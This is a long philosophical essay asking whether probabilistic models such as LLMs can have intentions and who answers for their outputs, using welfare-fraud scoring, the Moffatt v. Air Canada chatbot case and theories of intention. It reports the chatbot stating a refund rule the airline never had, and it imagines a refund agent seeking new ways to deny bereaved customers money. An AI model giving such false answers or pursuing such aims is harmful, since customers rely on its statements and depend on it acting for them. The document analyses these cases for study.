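# Can a Probabilistic Model Have Intentions, and Who Is Responsible for What It Outputs?

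## What does a probabilistic model produce, and how does an estimate become an act?

A probabilistic model assigns probabilities to possible answers, outcomes or next words. Welfare offices, banks and courts use such models to score people for risk. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are also probabilistic models. They compute how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. The probabilities a model computes are its estimate. The output is what people see, or what a machine carries out, based on that estimate, such as a label, a sentence or a command to another program. Philosophers reserve the word "act" for something an agent does for a reason, rather than something that merely happens in or through it, and they disagree about whether a model's output is ever the model's own act. The disagreement matters in practice because, when an output does harm,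 people want to know whether the system meant it and who is to blame.

### A risk score and a refund rule

People in Britain who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to compute the probability that a request is fraudulent, according to its official record from December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Suppose that one request scores 0.3, an illustrative figure because the record gives no real scores or cut-off.

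The 0.3 has no effect by itself; DWP staff review claimants who score above a threshold, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers. If the threshold is 0.25, an employee reviews the request and approves or declines it. If it is 0.5, the money typically arrives the same day unless another fraud check catches the request. The employee isn't told the score or whether the model selected the case, and DWP mixes in some low-scoring requests to guard against bias. Review delays approved requests by a median of one day. A declined claimant gets no advance, but she can ask again and her main claim continues. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told Parliament in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that staff had rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, directly saving less than £5 million.

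DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that the model was 2.9 times as effective at finding fraudulent requests as a random sample. But it counted a referral as correct whenever an employee refused payment, so the figure relies on staff judgement rather than independent proof of fraud. The model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but staff refused the older group's referred requests at only 0.58 times the rate for the younger group.

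In Rotterdam, whether the same 0.3 led to an investigation would have depended on everyone else's scores. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the city's model, found that between 2017 and 2021 officials ranked every welfare recipient by a score between 0 and 1 and sent the top 10 percent for investigation. Some investigations were document checks and others were home visits, and some people lost part or all of their benefits over small errors. The Municipality of Rotterdam stresses that an income consultant, not the model, determined whether benefits were lawful. The city suspended the system in 2021. The "yes fraud" label in the training data covered both deliberate and accidental breaches of the rules, so a high score was not an estimate that someone had meant to cheat.

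In the other case, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022. The reply included a sentence saying that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline had no such rule, and the reply linked to a page that stated the opposite. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36, applied for the refund within the week and did not get it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages. Air Canada never disclosed how its chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. But a language model can produce such a sentence, and how it does so explains a good deal about what people are asking when they ask "did it mean that?"

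### Training, scores and draws

Training starts from examples with known answers. Rotterdam's examples were people the city had already investigated. For a language model, the answers come from the text itself, because any passage shows which word came next (strictly, which token, meaning a word or piece of a word). Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights, example after example, to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on its task.

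*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) has a worked example small enough to follow by hand. The text so far is "The dog chased", and the vocabulary contains only three words. The network gives each word a score $z$: 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball", 0.1 for "car". A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

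Here $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can change. At $\tau = 1$ the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11. Dividing each by their sum, about 11.2, gives the middle column below. At $\tau = 0.5$ every score doubles before the exponential is taken, which widens the gap in probability between the most likely word and the others.

| Next word | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
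|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 0.659 | 0.864 |
| ball | 1.0 | 0.242 | 0.117 |
| car | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.019 |

(The paper rounds 0.864 to "approximately" 0.90, which is too high.) At a temperature of 2, the distribution flattens and the probability of "cat" falls to about 0.50.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. At temperature 1, the loss is 0.42 if the training text continues with "cat", 1.42 if it continues with "ball", and 2.32 if it continues with "car". Reducing the loss means raising the probability of the actual word. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that the other words become less probable only because the probabilities must add up to 1. Cross-entropy also doesn't account for how close a wrong word is in meaning to the actual one, a limitation noted in *When can Optimally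 Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026).

The loss measures how closely the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text, not whether the text is true. If many pages in that text describe a 90-day window for refund claims, training will make a sentence like that likely, whether or not a particular airline has such a rule. If "The dog chased" continues with "cat" 60 times in a hundred, "ball" 30 times and "car" 10 times, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training never requires the model to settle on one word, and *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) points out that a word is picked only when somebody uses the finished model.

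The program usually picks a word by sampling, which means drawing at random according to the probabilities. It can do this by laying the words end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picking the one where a random number lands. At temperature 1, "cat" covers the line up to 0.659 and "ball" covers it from there to 0.901, so a random number of 0.70 gives "ball". At temperature 0.5, "cat" reaches 0.864, so the same number gives "cat". The network and its scores are identical in both runs, so the sentence differs only because someone changed the temperature. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists other settings available to operators, including greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word, and methods that draw only from the top few candidates. As the temperature goes to zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, as *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language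 Models* (2025) observes, and the randomness disappears. Whichever method the operator picks, the program adds the chosen word to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one.

### Rewards and tools

Training a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text produces a base model. It continues passages plausibly but, according to Millière and Buckner, cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers then train it further on example conversations and on responses that people have ranked. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model samples responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and an update to the weights makes responses with higher rewards more likely. The scorer may be a second model trained on people's rankings, or an automatic check that a program runs or a sum is correct.

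In the three-word example, if the draw gives "ball" and the scorer rates it highly, the update raises the score of "ball" above 1.0, even if no writer in the training text ever put "ball" there. Bad responses often receive an explicit penalty too. *Diversity or Precision?* notes that ordinary next-word training never applies one. A probability in the finished chatbot therefore reflects what earned reward as well as what a writer would have put next. If the people ranking responses preferred confident answers, those answers became more likely, including some false ones.

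This is one reason Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that predicting words is all a model does from the fact that developers trained it to predict words. A system's training objective doesn't fully describe what the system learned to do. Their warning rules out one quick argument that a trained model has no intentions, but it leaves open whether the model has anything like them.

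A model with tools can produce commands as well as ordinary text. The commands are strings in a fixed format that a surrounding program recognizes and executes, for instance to search a database, send a message or issue a refund. The program adds the result to the text, and the model computes its next estimate from the longer text. This loop can run for hundreds of steps. The model still produces its output through scores, a softmax and usually a draw, but the output takes effect without anyone reading it first, unless the builders have added a pause for approval. If Air Canada's chatbot had been able to issue refunds, the false rule might have led it to refund Moffatt immediately, and the airline would have borne the loss instead of him.

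Small error rates also compound over long runs. If each step is right with probability 0.99 and the errors are independent, fifty steps all go right with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. This is only a rough guide, because real errors are rarely independent and a model may correct an earlier slip. The early text also stays in the input, which matters more for the question of intention. A plan that the model wrote at the first step can shape what it produces at the fiftieth, and this gives defenders of machine intention a stronger case than a single draw about a dog does.

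### What a score of 0.3 commits anyone to

A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the cases it scores at 30% turn out positive. Calibration is a property of a set of estimates, not of any single estimate. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred requests for an advance a 30% probability of fraud, about thirty are fraudulent and seventy honest, and the score can't be used to distinguish them. An honest claimant in that group has been unlucky, but the model has not made a mistake about her in the way that a witness who misidentified her would have.

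The threshold, the probability above which a score triggers an action, determines who bears the consequences of uncertainty. If it is below 0.3, staff examine all hundred requests, including seventy honest ones; if it is above 0.3, thirty fraudulent requests go through unless another check stops them. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, which the estimate does not measure. Rotterdam's top-10-percent rule did not need calibrated scores, because halving every score would not change the ranking. It did need a good ranking, but according to the city's own evaluation, which Lighthouse Reports obtained, the model was only 50 percent more accurate than random selection.

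Calibration can also fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) recounts a 2016 analysis of about 7,000 American defendants in which risk scores matched actual reoffending poorly. The encyclopedia leaves open whether that analysis was right. A language model's probabilities are also easy to misread. The 0.659 for "cat" is the probability that the word "cat" comes next, not the probability that the dog chased a cat. A model could predict text very well and still give high probability to a false refund rule.

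### Meaning it and answering for it

Intentionality and intention are easy to confuse in this debate. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the property of being about something. The belief that the rent is due on Friday has this property, and so does the hope that the rent won't go up. An intention is narrower. It is a state that settles what an agent will do and guides it in doing so, such as the intention to pay on Friday. Evidence that something inside a chatbot is about refunds would therefore not show that the chatbot intended to mislead a customer about them.

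Philosophers also distinguish derived from intrinsic intentionality. The lines on a map have derived intentionality, because they are about a coastline through people making and reading them that way. A traveller's belief about the coast has intrinsic intentionality, because it is about the coast for the traveller herself. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models have only the derived kind, and that the variation random sampling adds to their outputs is neither choice nor authorship. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, have grounds to dispute the first claim. The second looks hard to deny, given that a single random number turned "cat" into "ball", but it does not show that the process producing the probabilities contains nothing worth calling an intention.

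"Responsible" also has several meanings. Ice on a road can be causally responsible for a crash without being morally responsible for it. People are morally responsible for something when it is fitting to praise them, blame them or demand that they answer for it. Legal liability concerns whom the law punishes or makes pay, and a company can be liable without anyone deciding which employee, if any, deserves blame. In Moffatt's case, the chatbot's sentence helped to cause the purchases and the airline was liable. The Civil Resolution Tribunal did not need to decide whether any particular person at the airline was morally at fault.

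Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally to blame only if she had sufficient control over what happened (the control condition) and knew what she was doing, or was ignorant through her own fault (the knowledge condition). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists freedom to choose as a separate requirement, but it can be treated as part of control. When a decision involves a model, a person can meet one condition without meeting the other. A DWP employee who declines a request controls the payment and knows the evidence in front of her, but she does not know why the case reached her desk. Her superiors can change the threshold or retrain the model, and they have the fairness figures by age group, but they may never meet a claimant. At Air Canada, anyone in charge of the chatbot could have checked its replies against the bereavement page. By February 2023, when a representative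 admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words", the airline could no longer claim to be unaware of that error.

Whether a model intends anything depends on what happens inside it and what counts as an intention, while responsibility for its output depends on what people and institutions controlled and knew. Air Canada conflated these questions when it argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called it "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. His test for negligent misrepresentation required a duty of care, a misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care, reasonable reliance and a loss, but no intention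 on the chatbot's part. If the chatbot intended nothing, it remains open which people, if any, had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame. Even finding that it had intentions would not excuse the airline, since employers are often liable for employees who have intentions of their own.

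## What must be true of something for it to have an intention?

The tribunal could decide Moffatt's claim without saying what an intention is. Anyone who asks whether a chatbot meant what it wrote needs to say what one is, and philosophers disagree about that even for human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with three uses of the word. A woman may intend to fly to Toronto next month before she has done anything about it. She may open an airline's website with the intention of buying a ticket. When she clicks the button, she buys the ticket intentionally, whereas a toddler who buys one by leaning on the keyboard does not. Philosophers want to explain what these uses have in common, and much of their disagreement comes from which use they start with.

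Four simplified systems illustrate the differences. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below 19 degrees. A weather model trained on decades of observations puts the probability of rain tomorrow at 0.7. A chatbot answers one question about bereavement fares, and the conversation ends. A language model with tools spends a week clearing an airline's backlog of refund claims. It writes a plan on Monday, then spends the rest of the week reading claims, searching the booking system, issuing refunds and keeping notes.

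### Asking "Why?"

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, started from the question "Why are you doing that?", which people often ask one another. On her account, an act is intentional if this question applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach strikingly social. Someone who replies "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects the question, and it doesn't apply to the jerk of a person's leg as they fall asleep. But "for no particular reason" is a good answer, so a man who doodles idly during a phone call still doodles intentionally.

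The same question separates intentions from forecasts. If a traveller in a ticket queue says "I'm going to miss the 8.15" and is asked why, she gives evidence, such as the length of the queue. If another traveller says "I'm going to let the 8.15 go", he gives a reason, such as the next train being emptier. Anscombe counted both statements as predictions in a broad sense, but distinguished them by the kind of justification the speaker would offer. Only evidence could justify the weather model's 0.7, so on her account it is an estimate of the future and not an expression of intention, however accurate it is.

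Anscombe also requires that agents know what they are doing without observing themselves. A teacher writing on a blackboard with her eyes shut can still say what she is writing. Anscombe illustrated the point with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he puts in the basket. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that if either list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

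Next-word training of language models follows the detective's procedure, because the training algorithm changes the model's probabilities when they don't fit the text. But the refund model may use its Monday plan as a shopping list. If the plan is to pay small claims by Tuesday and the records show one unpaid, the model issues the refund instead of changing the plan. A system that learned entirely by the detective's method could therefore still produce and follow something with the shopper's direction of fit.

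A fluent answer to the customer's question "Why did you tell me that?" does not settle whether the chatbot has an intention in Anscombe's sense. The model computes the answer as a continuation of the text on the screen, and a bystander could have worked out a plausible reason from the same text. That would be the detective's kind of knowledge. Anscombe doubted that even people can settle what their intentions are just by announcing them. She also thought that animals have intentions, so she did not make speech a requirement. The chatbot's ability to answer "Why?" is therefore weaker evidence of intention than it may seem, and the thermostat's inability to answer is not the main reason to deny that it has intentions.

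The American philosopher Donald Davidson offered a counterexample to the knowledge requirement. A man presses hard on his pen, trying to make ten carbon copies at once. He doesn't know whether the tenth is legible, but if it is, he made it intentionally. Anscombe's defenders can reply that he at least knows what he is trying to do, though this weakens the requirement.

Some philosophers draw a more radical lesson from her book, which explains intentional action without treating intention as a mental state. Thompson has since argued that to intend to do something is to be already doing it, however little progress one has made. If he is right, researchers who search a neural network for the state that stores its intention are looking for the wrong sort of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a difficult case for this view, the intention to blink at three o'clock tomorrow. Blinking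 requires no preparation, so it is hard to say what someone with this intention is already in the middle of doing.

### Reasons that cause

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson asked what makes a reason the one on which somebody acted. Suppose a guest at a party is tired, but leaves only because her former husband has walked in. Either reason would justify leaving. Davidson answered that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to leave. He called it a primary reason, which consists of a desire, or some other favourable attitude, towards acts of a certain kind, and a belief that this act is of that kind.

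The lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* discuss Davidson's best-known example, in which a man flips a switch to light the room and also alerts a burglar he doesn't know is there. He turns on the light intentionally, because he wants light and believes the switch will provide it. He has no such desire or belief about alerting a burglar, so he does not do that intentionally, although the same finger movement does both.

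Davidson himself found the main difficulty. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought horrifies him so much that his hands shake, the rope slips and the other man falls. His desire and belief would explain an intentional killing, and they did cause his grip to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally. The philosopher Brewer says that the letting go does not depend on the reasons "in the right way". This difficulty is called the problem of deviant causes, and there is still no generally accepted account of what the right way is.

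Deviant causation could occur in machines too. Suppose the refund model has states that amount to wanting a certain claim paid and believing that a command would pay it. These states lead it to write such long notes about the claim that the payment program crashes. When the program restarts, it pays every claim in the queue, including that one. The model's states caused the claim to be paid, but the model did not pay it intentionally.

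According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think the problem is hopeless, while others try to solve it by requiring that the intention guide the movement, not merely set it off. If the second group is right, an experimenter would have to show both that a state inside a model causes a matching output and that the state steers the output, for instance by correcting it when something pushes it off course.

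Davidson's account also requires real beliefs and desires, and he thought that nothing could have one belief without a large network of others. That excludes the thermostat, whose single temperature reading connects with nothing else. The case of language models is less clear. According to Millière and Buckner, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that such models have internal representations but question whether these are stable enough to be beliefs, since rewording a prompt can change the answer.

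### Plans and commitments

Davidson later admitted that his 1963 account did not cover intentions that a person has not yet acted on. A critic may intend to review a book she has not opened, but she has done nothing so far that a belief and a desire could have caused. Davidson then proposed that an intention is an all-out judgement that an action is desirable.

Michael Bratman, whose *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* appeared in 1987, objected that people can choose between options when they judge neither to be better. Suppose a passenger thinks the 9.00 and the 9.15 trains are equally good. If intending to catch a train only meant judging it no worse than the alternatives, she could intend to catch both. She needs to settle on one. Once she has settled on the 9.00, she stops comparing trains unless something important changes, works out when to leave the house, and turns down a phone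 call at 9.00. Even a strong desire doesn't commit her to any of this, but for Bratman an intention does. It is a commitment that resists reconsideration, requires her to work out the means, and rules out incompatible plans.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman connects these features to the needs of agents who have limited resources and must coordinate with others. He also stresses that people often stick to a plan out of habit, without deciding again to do so. His description doesn't mention neurons, and the refund model has limited resources too. Replanning the whole week before each refund would be wasteful, and the model must coordinate with the airline's staff.

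We can therefore apply Bratman's account to the week-long task. If the plan functions as a commitment, then when the payment system goes offline on Wednesday, the model drafts letters to customers and returns to the refunds once the system is back. If a manager asks it to spend all Thursday on other work, it points out the conflict. If a court changes the rules on refunds, it revises the plan. Another model might write an equally good plan on Monday without being committed to it, and then respond to whatever claim came last as though the plan did not exist.

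Not everyone accepts that these commitments are a separate kind of mental state. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman names Audi, Beardsley and Churchland among the philosophers who reduce intentions to certain desires and beliefs. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regard the supposed demands of consistency as a "myth". They think there are reasons to act one way or another, but no extra rule about keeping intentions consistent. Bratman also allows that people do some things intentionally without planning them, such as catching a ball thrown without warning. The lack of a plan behind the chatbot's single answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer was unintentional, but it does mean that Bratman's account offers little support for the claim that the chatbot intended something.

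### Intended and foreseen results

In Anscombe's most famous example, a man pumps water into the cistern of a house, knowing that somebody has poisoned the water. In one version of the story, he pumps in order to kill the people inside. In the other, he pumps because that is his job, and he says he doesn't care about the poison. His movements, his knowledge and the resulting deaths are the same in both versions, but he intends the deaths in the first and merely foresees them in the second.

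Anscombe held that someone can do one thing in order to bring about another only if he would treat "but that won't bring it about" as an objection. If both men learn that the poison has lost its strength, the killer will stop pumping or look for another poison, while the employee will carry on because the news doesn't affect his reason for pumping. Bratman's account likewise implies that people look for means to the outcomes they intend, but not to those they merely foresee.

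Philosophers disagree about whether the employee poisons the household intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that he does, even though he does not intend to, so "intentionally" covers more than "intends". For Anscombe, the answer "I was only doing my job" does not make the poisoning intentional. Either way, he controlled the pump and knew about the poison, which is enough to blame him.

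People can apply this test to machines because it doesn't require an admission of intent. Suppose the refund model refuses every claim with missing paperwork, and its notes record that bereaved customers will lose out. If staff arranged to pay those customers separately, a model that had merely foreseen their loss would carry on as before. If the model instead looked for a new way to keep the money from them, observers would have some reason to say that their loss was its aim.

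### Good predictions and aboutness of one's own

Daniel Dennett thought it was a mistake to look for an extra ingredient behind such patterns. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described three ways to predict what a thing will do. People can apply physics to its parts, or assume that it will work as designed, as they do with alarm clocks. They can also treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act to satisfy those wants. Someone playing against a chess program cannot follow its electronics, but she can predict that it will not give away its queen. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if people can predict its behavior reliably and in rich detail in this third way, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it really has them.

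He knew that this might seem too generous. Talk of beliefs adds nothing in the case of a lectern. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move, but we can already predict that from physics. Thermostats barely qualify, and people rank much higher on the same scale. Treating the weather model this way helps little, because anyone who knows that its makers trained it to match past frequencies can predict its behaviour without supposing that it wants anything. It helps much more with the refund model. A manager who assumes that the model is trying to clear the backlog can predict that it will find a way round Wednesday's fault, which she could not predict from the network's billions of weights.

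Cappelen and Dever, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarize, reach a similar conclusion about the chatbot from ordinary speech. People say, literally, that a chatbot answered their question. Answering makes sense only as part of a network of beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies calling the output an answer also justifies attributing those beliefs and intentions to the chatbot. A critic can reject the first step by saying that "answer" here means no more than it does in "the calculator gave the wrong answer".

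In an older objection, Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a huge table of all possible exchanges. Observers could predict its behaviour from beliefs and desires as easily as a person's, but it seems to have neither. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not such tables, because they demonstrably produce text that was not in their training data. Block's example still suggests that whether a system has intentions depends partly on what happens inside it, and not only on how well observers can predict it.

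John Searle gave the most uncompromising version of that claim. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he imagined himself in a room, following an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to pass out in reply to the characters passed in. The replies look fluent to Chinese speakers outside, but Searle understands none of them. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it manipulates symbols by their shape, and this alone cannot make them mean anything to it. He later added a third category, *as-if* intentionality, to the intrinsic and derived kinds. It covers things that people only describe as if they had mental states, such as a dry lawn they call thirsty. For Searle, Dennett's thermostat has only this as-if intentionality.

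All four systems fail on this view, and neither a longer task nor better tools would help. Searle considered the suggestion of putting the computer in a robot with cameras and motors, and replied that these would only supply more symbols. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines. But he claimed that a machine would need causal powers equal to a brain's to think, and that running a program does not provide them.

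Critics have long replied that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one component, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he does not. Dennett went further and rejected intrinsic intentionality for people as well. He argued that natural selection built human brains to serve purposes that no brain chose, so human aboutness is also derived. If he is right, the fact that a chatbot's aboutness comes from its makers does not by itself show that it lacks what people have.

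### What training rewarded

Function-based accounts use a state's history to explain what it represents. A frog's brain enters a certain state when a fly passes, and sometimes when a bee does. We could say that the state represents flies and was wrong about the bee, or that it correctly represents flies-or-bees. The standard reason for choosing the first, which Millière and Buckner describe, is that the state's function is to detect flies, because natural selection preserved it for doing so. Learning can also give a state a function, so a state inside a network can be correct or mistaken by a standard that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets it.

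The philosopher Patrick Butlin extends this reasoning from aboutness to goals in "Machine Learning, Functions and Goals", an article in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2022). A heart has a function, pumping blood, but it isn't an agent and pursues no goal. What more does a goal require? Butlin's answer is a history of learning that was sensitive to what outputs lead to later. He finds it in reinforcement learning and illustrates it with a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. For each situation $s$ and action $a$, the program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to come. After each action, it corrects the estimate in the direction of the error

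$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ is a number that discounts later rewards, and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimate for the best action in the new situation.

In an invented game, a program can grab a coin worth 1 point, which ends the round, or pull a lever that earns nothing but opens a door to a treasure worth 10. All estimates start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each correction removes the whole error. When the program first takes the treasure, the error is $10 + 0 - 0 = 10$, so its estimate for taking the treasure rises to 10. The next time it pulls the lever, the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$. Its estimate is now 9 for the lever and at most 1 for the coin, so it chooses the lever, although pulling the lever has never earned a point. It pulls the lever because doing so led to the treasure, and for Butlin an output with that explanation is an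 action in pursuit of a goal.

The weather model has no such history. Training compares each estimate with the weather that followed, and the forecast has no effect on what comes next. Butlin treats an image classifier the same way, as having a function but no goal. He excludes the thermostat because it never learned anything, though he concedes that the learning requirement needs more defence than he gives it. Dennett had asked why evolution or design could not serve in place of learning.

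Base language models fail for the same reason as the weather model, since their outputs during next-word training do not change the text that comes next. Chatbots are harder to classify because developers also train them by reinforcement. If the whole reply counts as one output and its reward ends the episode, the chatbot resembles a gambler choosing among slot machines, and Butlin does not generally count such systems as agents. If each word counts as an output, early words lead to reward through the later words they make possible, which resembles Butlin's lever example. Butlin's article does not settle which way of counting outputs is right.

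The refund model qualifies as an agent if its developers rewarded it for results at the end of long tasks. If they had instead trained a copy to imitate the records of a successful model step by step, the copy might behave identically, but Butlin would still deny that it was an agent, because consequences never shaped its own learning. In later work reported by Millière and Buckner, he argues that many systems built on language models arguably pursue goals but mostly lack desires, since designers specify the goals and the systems do not form an integrated set of their own. A goal in his sense is also weaker than an intention, because we can say that the Atari program has a goal without supposing that it decided on one.

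### Six answers to one question

The table applies each account to the four systems. The entries for Butlin are about goals. An intention presumably requires a goal, but having a goal is not enough to have an intention.

| Account | Thermostat | Weather model | Chatbot, one answer | Week-long task | Premise behind the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anscombe | No | No | Doubtful | Possible | Agents know what they are doing, and why, without observing themselves |
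| Davidson | No | No | If a belief and a desire caused the answer in the right way | On the same condition | A reason must both justify and cause the act |
| Bratman | No | No | Little sign of one | Yes, if the plan constrains later steps | Intentions are commitments that organize later conduct |
| Dennett | Barely | Barely, if at all | Yes, modestly | Yes | Successful prediction is all there is to having such states |
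| Searle | No | No | No | No | Aboutness must be intrinsic, and a program cannot supply it |
| Butlin | No | No | Depends on training and on what counts as one output | Yes, if training rewarded later results | Goals come from learning that was sensitive to consequences |

Knowing more about the machines would reduce some of these disagreements. Davidson's and Bratman's conditions both concern what a system's states do, so experiments on the refund model could in principle show whether it meets them. A follower of Anscombe would want to know whether the model's account of its reasons draws on whatever produced its behaviour.

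Other disagreements would remain even if engineers could trace every calculation the refund model made all week. Dennett would say that it intended to clear the backlog, and Searle would say that it only behaved as if it did, without either of them missing a fact about the machine. They disagree about people in the same way. Searle thinks that human thoughts are about things in a sense that goes beyond what helps an observer predict behaviour, and Dennett does not.

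Dennett and Butlin disagree about the imitating copy in the same way. Philosophers had that argument long before language models, about an imagined "swampman", a perfect replica of a living adult assembled by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that the swampman would not be an agent at first, because it has no history of learning. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject his verdict on the copy too. A person who blurts out a reply raises the same problem as the chatbot. On Bratman's view there may be no plan behind the reply, while Davidson looks for a belief and a desire.

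The accounts come closest to agreeing on the thermostat and the weather model, and of these only the weather model estimates probabilities. Probability does not appear in any of the six premises. So critics need a further argument if they think a chatbot cannot intend anything because it works by probabilities. The obvious candidate is an argument based on the random draw that picks each word.

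## Does choosing words by sampling from probabilities rule out intention?

A chatbot asked the same question about refunds twice may give two different answers because the random numbers came out differently. Keshet, who works in electrical and computer engineering at the Technion in Haifa, defends a version of the view that, because of this randomness, nothing in the machine meant either answer. His argument depends less on the random draw than on the claim that nothing inside a language model is about anything for the model itself.

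### From commitment to responsibility

He concludes that systems built on transformers, the network design behind most language models, are not fit subjects of moral responsibility. His premise is that responsibility requires an agent whose acts express commitments. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend has committed herself to a course of action, however bad, and has to answer for it, whereas someone who hurts a friend during an epileptic seizure has made no such commitment.

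Keshet argues that commitment requires both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take an act as one's own. A person who intends to keep a promise knows what would count as keeping it, can tell when she has failed, and can own or disown the failure. Keshet identifies this kind of agency with free will, in the sense that matters for blame. His last premise is that transformer models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to own an act. The argument doesn't need this claim about free will, because if responsibility requires commitment, and commitment requires two things that models lack, then models are not responsible, whatever free will is.

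Sampling is not part of any of these premises and is used only to support the last one. He argues that randomness makes an output less predictable but doesn't give it an author. His other support is that training rewards models for matching patterns in language, not for grasping truth. A model that has seen only text relates words to other words, never to things. He thinks adding images or sound helps little because text still tends to dominate the output. He also sees little help in having models write out several solutions and keep the most common one, because a model can count solutions without recognizing that one has better reasons behind it.

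Keshet also argues, against Dennett, that successfully predicting a system's behavior doesn't make any of its states meaningful to it, or make it the author of what it does. This won't persuade Dennett's followers, who deny that there is any further kind of meaning.

He replies to functionalists that a system could match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. This is a good answer to people who look only at behaviour, and Ned Block makes the same point with his giant table of conversations. But functionalists also care about what causes what inside the system, so they can reject Block's table. He would have to show them that no state in the network plays the role of an intention, but his evidence is about how such networks work in general.

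Compatibilists hold that an act can be free even if earlier causes determined it, provided those causes worked in the right way, for instance through a process that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this, so he does not think a model must be unpredictable to be free. But he argues that statistical correlations govern a model's behaviour, so it does not respond to reasons. His argument assumes that a process governed by statistical correlations cannot also respond to reasons.

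### Letting a coin decide

Suppose the passenger who cannot choose between the 9.00 and the 9.15 tosses a coin and gets tails, which she had assigned to the 9.15. She boards that train intentionally. If a friend asks why she took it, she can answer that both trains suited her and the coin came up tails. A random process can therefore be part of an intentional choice, although it does not make the choice itself.

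One difference between the two cases favours Keshet's side. The passenger decided to toss the coin, chose what each side would stand for, and could have ignored the result. A language model does not decide to have its words drawn at random. An operator sets the temperature, and a separate program makes the draw. If deciding to toss the coin makes the passenger the author of the outcome, the chatbot's operator looks more like an author than the chatbot does. The coin example shows that intention is compatible with randomness, but it does not show that a model has the passenger's control over the random process.

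Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, point to a more damaging difference. They imagine a woman, Sita, telling someone which subway line to take. She can choose among many wordings, but they all express the same thing. The next words available to a model need not express the same thing, and some are fragments with no meaning. Each sampled word also constrains the ones after it, so the same question can get contradictory answers on different days, with nothing in the context to explain the change.

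How much sampling matters depends on the probabilities. Suppose a chatbot has written "You must apply for the refund" and is about to add "before" or "after" the journey, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The draw decides which rule the customer reads, and it is hard to say that the model intended to state either. Now suppose the options are "before" at 0.98 and "prior to" at 0.02. Both give the same rule, so chance affects only the style, as it does with Sita. Bratman's account supports this distinction, because an intention settles what an agent will do, and in the first case nothing settled which rule the model would state until the draw. Anyone with access to the chatbot could test an answer by generating it a hundred times and counting how many versions agree. Wide disagreement would be evidence that the model didn't intend the answer, though agreement would not prove that it did.

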